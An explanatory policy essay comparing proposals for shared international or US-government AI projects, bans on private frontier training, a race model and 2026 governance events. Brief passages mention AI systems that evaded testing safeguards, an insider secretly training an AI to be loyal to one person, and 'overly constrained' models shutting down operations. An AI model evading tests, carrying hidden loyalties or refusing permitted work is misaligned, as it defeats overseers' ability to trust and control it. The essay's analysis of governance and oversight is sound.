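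The search for safer designs is also the main reason for the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safe systems to be less capable or slower to develop, a drawback researchers call the safety tax. They mention cognitive emulation, which tries to make AI predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. (Andrea Miotti, one of the three, worked at Conjecture, which was developing it.) They concede that safer designs have little empirical evidence behind them so far, and that none of their examples could compete with ordinary models trained on more compute. A laboratory that deliberately built weaker models would probably fail if private companies could still sell stronger ones, just as the eNaira and the Clipper chip failed against private products that people preferred.

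The laboratory would be one of the most secure sites in the world, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and each researcher would see only part of the work. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives, could go to prison for leaking secrets, and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Some of their safety research might be dangerous. For example, a method that got the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest existing models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers in member countries.

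MAGIC is collective in that any country could join and would share the benefits. The United States and China might lead the founding group. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results from narrow systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Members could easily share these discoveries because copying them costs almost nothing. General-purpose models would come later and could earn a lot of money, which members would have to divide.

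Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most sensitive research, because wide access would make secrets harder to keep. They do not say how members would vote, who would decide whether a model was safe, or what share of the money each country would get. Governments would be most likely to disagree on these questions.

These proposals also don't address whether governments would agree to them. Under the proposals, the United States and a few other countries would ban large training runs at home, and these bans would later become the basis of a treaty. That could require the US government to stop the world's leading AI companies before China had promised anything.

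### The Island, GUARD and a ban by level of risk

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, proposed a simpler version six months before MAGIC in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He called it "The Island" and presented it as a thought experiment. Experts would work in a sealed facility to build "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until they were provably safe. Companies could still make narrow AI under rules like those for new medicines. MAGIC would ban training runs above a certain size, but the Island would ban trying to build God-like AI, so courts might have to decide what a company was trying to build.

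Hogarth uses CERN as a precedent, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. CERN shows that countries can share an expensive research centre for decades without a profit motive. But it is a poor precedent for a ban, because no law stopped anyone else from building an accelerator, and an American one, the Tevatron, competed with CERN until 2011. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results, while MAGIC would keep its most important results secret.

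Later in 2023 the British government put Hogarth, who had proposed the Island, in charge of a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Private development continued. The institute does research and tests companies' models with their consent, as Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, notes in a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank.

Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*. The plan calls for national measures first, then international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing. One of these institutions would be GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. The plan aims to prevent anyone, including GUARD, from developing superintelligence for 20 years. MAGIC has no such waiting period and could, in principle, go as far as its safety proofs allowed. The national policy briefs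 in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would also prohibit some abilities that might lead to superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking, and would require licences for other advanced AI.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would ban AI by level of risk:

- Low-risk AI would need no international rules.
- Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
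- Only an international joint laboratory could develop or run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safeguards.

This avoids choosing between a monopoly and a complete halt, but regulators would have to predict how dangerous a model would be before anyone had trained it.

### Forethought's project led by democracies

In 2024 Forethought leaned against merging Western AI projects, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a single project if several democracies control it. It compares this arrangement with three others:

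| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Drawbacks of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy, is likelier to share benefits and might have a longer lead | More bureaucracy, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing, and probably better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
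| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimacy, and less chance of including China |

Forethought's draft treaty is modeled on Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted according to how much they had invested, and the United States began with a majority. A small group quickly reached a temporary agreement, which a larger membership replaced with a permanent one in 1973. The draft treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

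The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The other eight founders could therefore block the United States on major decisions but could never outvote it. Together they would own only 15% of the project.

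Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has AGI. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut them all down. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and using the weights would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

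Members would ban frontier training outside the project, but the project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do its development, much as the Atomic Energy Commission used General Electric. Forethought's treaty would not bind non-members, but it would offer those that stopped frontier training cheap access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any that continued would lose AI-related trade with members. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely.

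The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the project would then be far enough ahead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. The plan is a large gamble for anyone who doubts that the member governments would pause.

The United States might join an international laboratory to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China or start a rival project. Forethought thinks these threats would be much more believable if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as roughly as important as electricity or the internet, which would make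 an international laboratory less likely.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies, which would operate under stronger corporate governance and government rules. This would require no new laboratory and no ban on private development. He calls the model very imperfect but more practical and inclusive than projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. However, shareholders would profit from AI's success, so they might be reluctant to vote for a pause.

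### An allied partnership that absorbs its rivals later

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase investment according to the results. The partnership would absorb the remaining frontier projects only in the fourth phase, and would seek agreements with adversaries in the fifth. Private companies could therefore keep training large models for years, under regulation, while governments found out whether they could run a laboratory together, whereas MAGIC would impose the ban before governments knew this.

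Belfield expects rising costs to partly achieve what a ban would, by limiting who can train frontier models. He calculated in 2024 that, if trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and about 5 gigawatts of power, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and countries could then afford one. The leading companies have kept up with the costs so far, so rising costs do not yet guarantee that a joint project would be the only one. As an incentive, Belfield would also let countries import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

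### Whether one laboratory would be safer

*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that a worldwide limit on compute would let a single laboratory do safety research without being drawn into a race. This is convincing if the limit holds everywhere. If China or a secret project stayed outside it, the laboratory would face the same pressure to hurry as companies do now. Forethought's coalition would have rivals from the start, and its attempt to stay far ahead might make them speed up.

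The case for greater legitimacy is stronger, at least compared with a project run by one country. Forethought argues that each member of a coalition would fear losing power to the others and so would insist on checks. Even so, Forethought describes the founding group it proposes as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MAGIC would admit any country but keep most of them out of the advanced research, so they would have to trust the few that took part.

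International projects can be very slow. Hausenloy and colleagues cite ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, as an example of a shared facility. It was originally due to start operating in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. A similar delay to MAGIC would do little harm, and might even be welcome, if nobody else were building advanced AI, but it would be much more serious for a coalition with a rival close behind. Any laboratory would also need to act within hours if a model behaved dangerously. Forethought's proposal partly solves this by letting the United States decide most questions, but that gives the other members less control. The shutdown switches would be faster, but a country with access to one could also use it as a threat in an unrelated dispute.

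One laboratory would be easier to guard against theft than several companies, but a thief who got in would find all the best work in one place. Splitting the weights, as Forethought proposes, would reduce that risk because nobody could run a stolen part alone. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military kept the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Soviet spies still infiltrated it. Fuchs came with the British team, and an international laboratory would have to admit scientists from many more countries. Americans on the project spied too, so excluding foreigners would not have been enough. Countries that received a fair share of the benefits would have less reason to steal, though a country that wanted AI for military use might not be satisfied with cheap access.

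One laboratory would also be a single point of failure. If its managers adopted a faulty method for judging whether models were safe, no independent team with comparable models could discover the mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This seems sensible, but more sites would be harder to guard, and laboratories free to choose their own approach might start racing each other.

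The claim that one shared laboratory would be safer therefore depends mostly on whether the ban is worldwide. If it is, slow decisions matter less and the laboratory can run several research teams. Under a partial ban, the laboratory still has competitors and is more bureaucratic than they are. Forethought's design is the more realistic of the two about who would join, but for that reason it can be expected to reduce racing less.

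### Where governments stood in 2026

Governments are discussing an international body that would supervise AI but not build it. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. It also suggested exploring a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

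Some critics find even this proposal too centralized. Komaitis supports the testing but would prefer many expert bodies that can challenge both governments and companies, much like the separate organizations that coordinate different parts of the internet. The larger obstacle is the United States, because MAGIC would need its president's consent. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body, but *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders described Washington as reluctant. In the same article, Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

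The leading companies also favour supervision. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about the US government's role, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that on 9 November companies and governments pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

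The closest thing to a shared laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines public computing capacity with private investment. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years to the non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is more than €1 billion and that the laboratory is due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, roughly a thousand times EFAI's initial funding.

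EFAI is a public competitor meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers, whereas MAGIC's supporters wanted a shared laboratory in order to end the AI race. At the Paris summit where leaders launched EFAI, President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

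Researchers had already made the case for such a project. Uppsala University (2026) describes a memo warning that mid-sized economies must either depend on foreign AI or risk falling behind, unless they pool their resources to build their own. The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that these economies could produce competitive models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The plans address safety to some extent. The think tank CFG, for example, supports a European project focused on more reliable models (*Frontier AI Initiative*). But if Hausenloy and colleagues are right about the safety tax, such a project will have trouble competing unless customers will pay for reliability.

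Other campaigners want a ban that does not start with a shared laboratory. Browne proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then seek other countries' support for a worldwide ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development.

Supporters of stronger international control often expect governments to act only after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only in a crisis, and Hogarth thought in 2023 that it would probably take a catastrophe to get governments to act. Forethought published its draft treaty partly so that leaders would have a plan ready if opinion changed suddenly. The Finnish-Norwegian call cites AI systems that had recently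 evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Those incidents led more than 30 countries to ask for mandatory testing, but not for a ban on private development.

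## Proposals for a single US government AI project

The United States could set up a national AI project without a treaty, and most of the companies it would need are already subject to American law. The best-known versions do not start with a ban. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to merge the leading companies into one project. A congressional advisory commission wanted the government to hire them. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, the only one of the three that exists, lets them continue their own development. But a large enough project could end private frontier development without a ban by taking most of the chips.

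### Aschenbrenner's forecast

*IV. The Project*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This is mainly a forecast, though he also thinks such a project is the only sane option. He compares the change he expects to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending. He expects a similarly fast shift once AI does something frightening, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or once Chinese spies are found in the leading laboratories.

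Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies, rather than literal nationalization. It might use contracts like those the Defense Department has with Boeing. The AI companies would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily." A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. The project would therefore absorb private frontier work. He proposes no law against a company that refuses to join, but his quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest it would have little choice.

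His case for the project rests partly on who should command such a powerful system. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that a country with a constitution and centuries-old courts should not rely on the good character of chief executives. He also expects months in which leaders have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data, such as whether to delay a training run over a worrying test result when China may be catching up. He thinks regulation would be too slow for this, though he is not confident that a government project would be competent either.

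Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, companies could develop civilian uses again after the dangerous period. He points out that Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. His other example is atomic energy, but companies waited longer there than he implies. They didn't get permission to own reactors until eight years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

By December 2026 the government had not merged the companies, though Aschenbrenner's forecast still had two years left. The NSA's reported request that the companies pause their cryptography research is the kind of government involvement he expected.

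### The Commission's recommendation and Tegmark's objection

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its ten key recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Taken literally, the second half of that definition describes superintelligence.

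The recommendation contains two specific measures: Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating. This is the government's highest priority rating for military orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. The commissioners did not ask Congress to ban private development or set a budget. Despite its name, the proposal was closer to a very large purchasing programme, in which private work would continue and the government would pay for much of it.

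The next day Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this "a suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. He argues that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. In his view, nobody knows how to control such a system and a country in a race would have no time to find out, so the winner would lose control of what it had built.

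Tegmark overstates how much experts agree. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Tegmark also accuses the Commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but the recommendation does not discuss control at all. This is a serious omission in a plan to build AGI as fast as possible.

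His objection applies equally to OpenAI and Google, so it supports a ban on building AGI but not a state version. He would prefer the government to promote "Tool AI", which strengthens particular fields such as medicine, science and defence without replacing human control.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created on 24 November 2025, is in some ways closer to Tegmark's tools than to the Commission's race, although its founding order also describes a race. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and puts the Energy Department in charge. The department must build a platform that combines its supercomputers, commercial cloud services, government scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents on the platform would test hypotheses and automate research, in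 some cases by directing robotic laboratories.

The order directs the department to work with companies that have advanced models or computing power, and to write rules on who owns the resulting inventions and how to protect trade secrets. It does not restrict private AI.

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and its first supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. Another applies AI to the design, licensing and running of nuclear plants. The department now calls all of this "Super Intelligence", which is confusing because the department uses that phrase for AI in general.

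Much of the Genesis Mission's AI comes from the companies that a state monopoly would replace. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, but both houses of Congress rejected the request, and a Senate committee's draft allowed about $467.8 million for work related to Genesis. The companies' commitments are more than five times the Senate figure, though they are not an annual budget. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding".

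A state programme also competes with other public research for money. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil denied diverting research funds to Genesis. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, but so far it has been reluctant to provide $1 billion for Genesis, which threatens no company's business.

### How a project could cause a ban by taking the chips

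A president could use the Defense Production Act to turn a project like the Commission's into a monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the president's powers under the Act to make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and to control how suppliers distribute essential materials, services and facilities. A president could use the first power to make cloud companies work for the project and the second to send it most of the chips.

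Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five leading American developers were together using computing capacity equal to about 6.1 million H100 chips. If the project took the equivalent of 5 million, the developers would have 1.1 million left, or about 220,000 each. That is little more than a third of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of them, was using, and they would need much of it to serve existing customers.

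The government could also claim only new chips and leave existing ones with their owners. If the project's training compute kept growing fivefold a year and a private company got no new chips, the company's largest training run would be a fifth the size of the project's after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Better training methods would make up some of the difference, but probably not for long.

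A ban of this kind would not require Congress to set a limit on model size. It would also lack a statute's safeguards, such as a published definition of the offence and a legislative vote. Companies might learn that private frontier training had ended only when their chip orders stopped arriving. The courts might also block the ban.

### Safety features for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and proposes seven features:

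1. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could also challenge decisions anonymously.
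2. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major step by a supermajority. The developers would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe.
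4. An audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A separate body would track China's progress and plan for crises, including theft of the model weights, threats of war and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, for example by building controls into chips.
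7. The project would limit how far AI could speed up its own research. If development went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

The crisis-planning body has a good historical justification. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. People building AGI have a similar reason to exaggerate how close a rival is, so someone else should make the estimate.

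The safety case is the most demanding requirement, because nobody can yet make a complete one for a model much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would therefore delay AGI until researchers made several breakthroughs. It would be hard for a project to follow both her rules and the Commission's instruction to race. If China appeared to be close behind, the board would come under great pressure to accept a weaker case, and Congress could change the law that gave the board its authority.

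### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of why competing developers might neglect safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c − s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

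A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team gains *e* by being the one that built it. The benefit of the cut is therefore *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, the extra chance of a disaster multiplied by the team's chance of winning anyway. Teams stop cutting when benefit and cost are equal:

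*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams mean more risk, because each one is less likely to win and so expects less harm from its own carelessness. A larger *μ* lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team must set its own just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore set *s* as high as Δ/*e* before the second team gains by overtaking, which means it can be more cautious when its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

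### Merging the American developers

Suppose that five American and two Chinese developers are racing, with *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.4. Washington then merges the five American teams into one, which leaves three teams. Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. The three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
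|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger: 7 teams, enmity 0.4 | 64% | 74% | 69% |
| After it: 3 teams, enmity 0.4 | 17% | 58% | 46% |
| After it: 3 teams, enmity 0.8 | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| After it: 3 teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The percentages depend on arbitrary values of *μ* and *e*, so they are not forecasts, and the comparisons between rows are more useful. If enmity stays the same, the merger reduces the risk in every column, but by much less when teams know something about capabilities. That case is closer to the real situation, because AI companies publish test scores and outsiders rank their models.

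The merger could easily double the enmity, which would eliminate most or all of the benefit. It would end the mainly commercial rivalries between American companies but leave the rivalry with China, and it would turn a contest between firms into one between governments. Raising *e* represents this change only roughly, because the model uses a single value of *e* for all teams.

The best argument for merging is that a real project would combine five companies' chips and researchers and might pull far ahead, but the example treats the merged team as no more capable than any other. If everyone's capability is known and enmity is 0.4, a lead of 0.1 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.25, and a lead of 0.3 raises that to 0.75. But if enmity doubles to 0.8, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.375. The lead would also shrink if China merged its own developers in response.

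This model assumes that teams take risks only because of competition, so a team with no rivals would take none. That is probably its least realistic assumption. Officials running the only project could still cut corners to meet a president's deadline or because they were overconfident.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. This exception matters little for an all-out race, where cutting corners is likely to help a lot.

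### Power in the hands of a few officials

Aschenbrenner and Forethought both fear that someone could use advanced AI to seize power, but they draw opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner worries about company executives and trusts the institutions that already restrain the US military. He notes that the US does not give private companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check. Forethought worries more about a single project closely tied to the president.

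Forethought describes several ways a single project could enable a seizure of power. The project could keep its best system for itself, and the gap between insiders and everyone else could become very large. Someone inside could also secretly train the AI to be loyal to one person while it appeared to serve the public, and few outsiders would be able to detect this. A single project would also get far more of the president's attention than any one of several projects would, which would make it less independent.

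Aschenbrenner trusts, among other institutions, generals who refuse illegal orders. That check works because a coup needs the cooperation of many people. A government whose AI could do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials would need fewer of them. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about companies, where an executive planning a coup might not need employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them.

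Designers could limit the project's right to earn money, lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and require it to publish its risk assessments. Forethought has not seen a plan it considers strong enough, and asks what would make a very powerful project obey such rules. If a government monopoly broke its rules, only other parts of the same government could act against it.

Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its researchers' estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field think. Someone who put the chance at 50% could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for a slower, more careful project, but would still need evidence that a single project would be slower and more careful.

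### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises a different problem. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may attack the rival's project first, for instance by hacking it. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. They present this as a description of how major powers may soon behave, not as advice to attack, and contrast it with calls for the United States to seize a lasting monopoly through superintelligence.

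A government project would be an obvious target. If the United States announced a race through a national programme, China would learn what it intends and where to aim, even though private companies might be just as close to superintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends preparing for a nuclear-armed rival to threaten military action, possibly including nuclear strikes. Forethought suggests that China might blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Even Aschenbrenner expects the project to need protection against outright attack.

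On the other hand, an attack on a government facility is more likely to start a war than an attack on a company, which might deter a rival. The threat also has to be believable. Barnett and Scher point out that countries must be able to see each other's progress and interfere with it, while still keeping their models safe from terrorists. They think this is possible now because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, but that this could change. If an American project became so secure that China could not judge its progress, China might attack early out of fear.

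### Better security and control over release

Supporters of a single project answer many of these objections by pointing to the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner argues that the companies' safety precautions will be useless if China steals their model weights, because everyone's safety will then depend on how careful China is. He thinks stopping a determined state would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed government rooms and guards around the data centres. Companies could not do all of this alone, but the government could help several of them do it.

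Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, unless it grew much bigger than today's companies combined, giving spies more employees and buildings to target. It concludes that merging projects would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. The security argument therefore addresses worries about terrorists better than it supports merging as a way to secure a lead over China.

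A single project could also control what it released. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this as an advantage because the project could set one level of danger at which all work would pause. Companies have set such levels for themselves, but the version of Anthropic's policy she cites let the company relax its own safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A project with no domestic rival would not need that exception, although it would control only American models.

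Control over release also makes a monopoly dangerous, because a project that can keep a model from terrorists could also keep it from rival experts, opposition parties and foreign allies. To limit that power, Forethought suggests confining the central project to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models nearly as capable as its best with the firms that adapt and sell them.

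Aschenbrenner considers some form of government project inevitable and wants people to start designing it early. Forethought agrees that planning would be useful if a project were certain, but does not think one is. Rising costs may leave fewer developers but still more than one, because two companies can split the market and both make a profit if sales are more than double the cost of development. The government could also meet its security needs by contracting with several companies, as it does for weapons. Forethought also suggests keeping several private developers and requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

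## Government stakes and controls without a ban: the United States and China in 2026

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had banned private frontier AI or taken over a leading developer. The US government had tried to control the companies through contracts, testing and pressure, while politicians on the left and right proposed that the public own part of them. China steered its private laboratories through registration, state purchasing and access to compute. Such measures can give a government some of what it would want from a state monopoly, such as a say over dangerous models or a share of the profits, without shutting down private developers.

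### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military on the condition that the military not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Pentagon originally agreed to these restrictions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

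On 24 February Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped that idea and decided instead to ban Anthropic across the government and formally label it a "supply chain risk", according to the national security law site Lawfare. The label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with calling the product a security risk.

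Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation because the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Officials disagreed about the company. In early September, Curi reported that the Pentagon was standing by the blacklist despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

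On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and saw no retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

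Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But the company continued to train and sell models, and it could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. Even the military did not entirely stop using Anthropic's products. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

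A state laboratory could not have refused in the same way. Officials would have decided whether the military could use the model for surveillance, and no company could have sued them. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set these limits, because neither the Pentagon nor a supplier should have the final say. Congress could do that whether the laboratory was public or private.

### Voluntary testing and an improvised restriction

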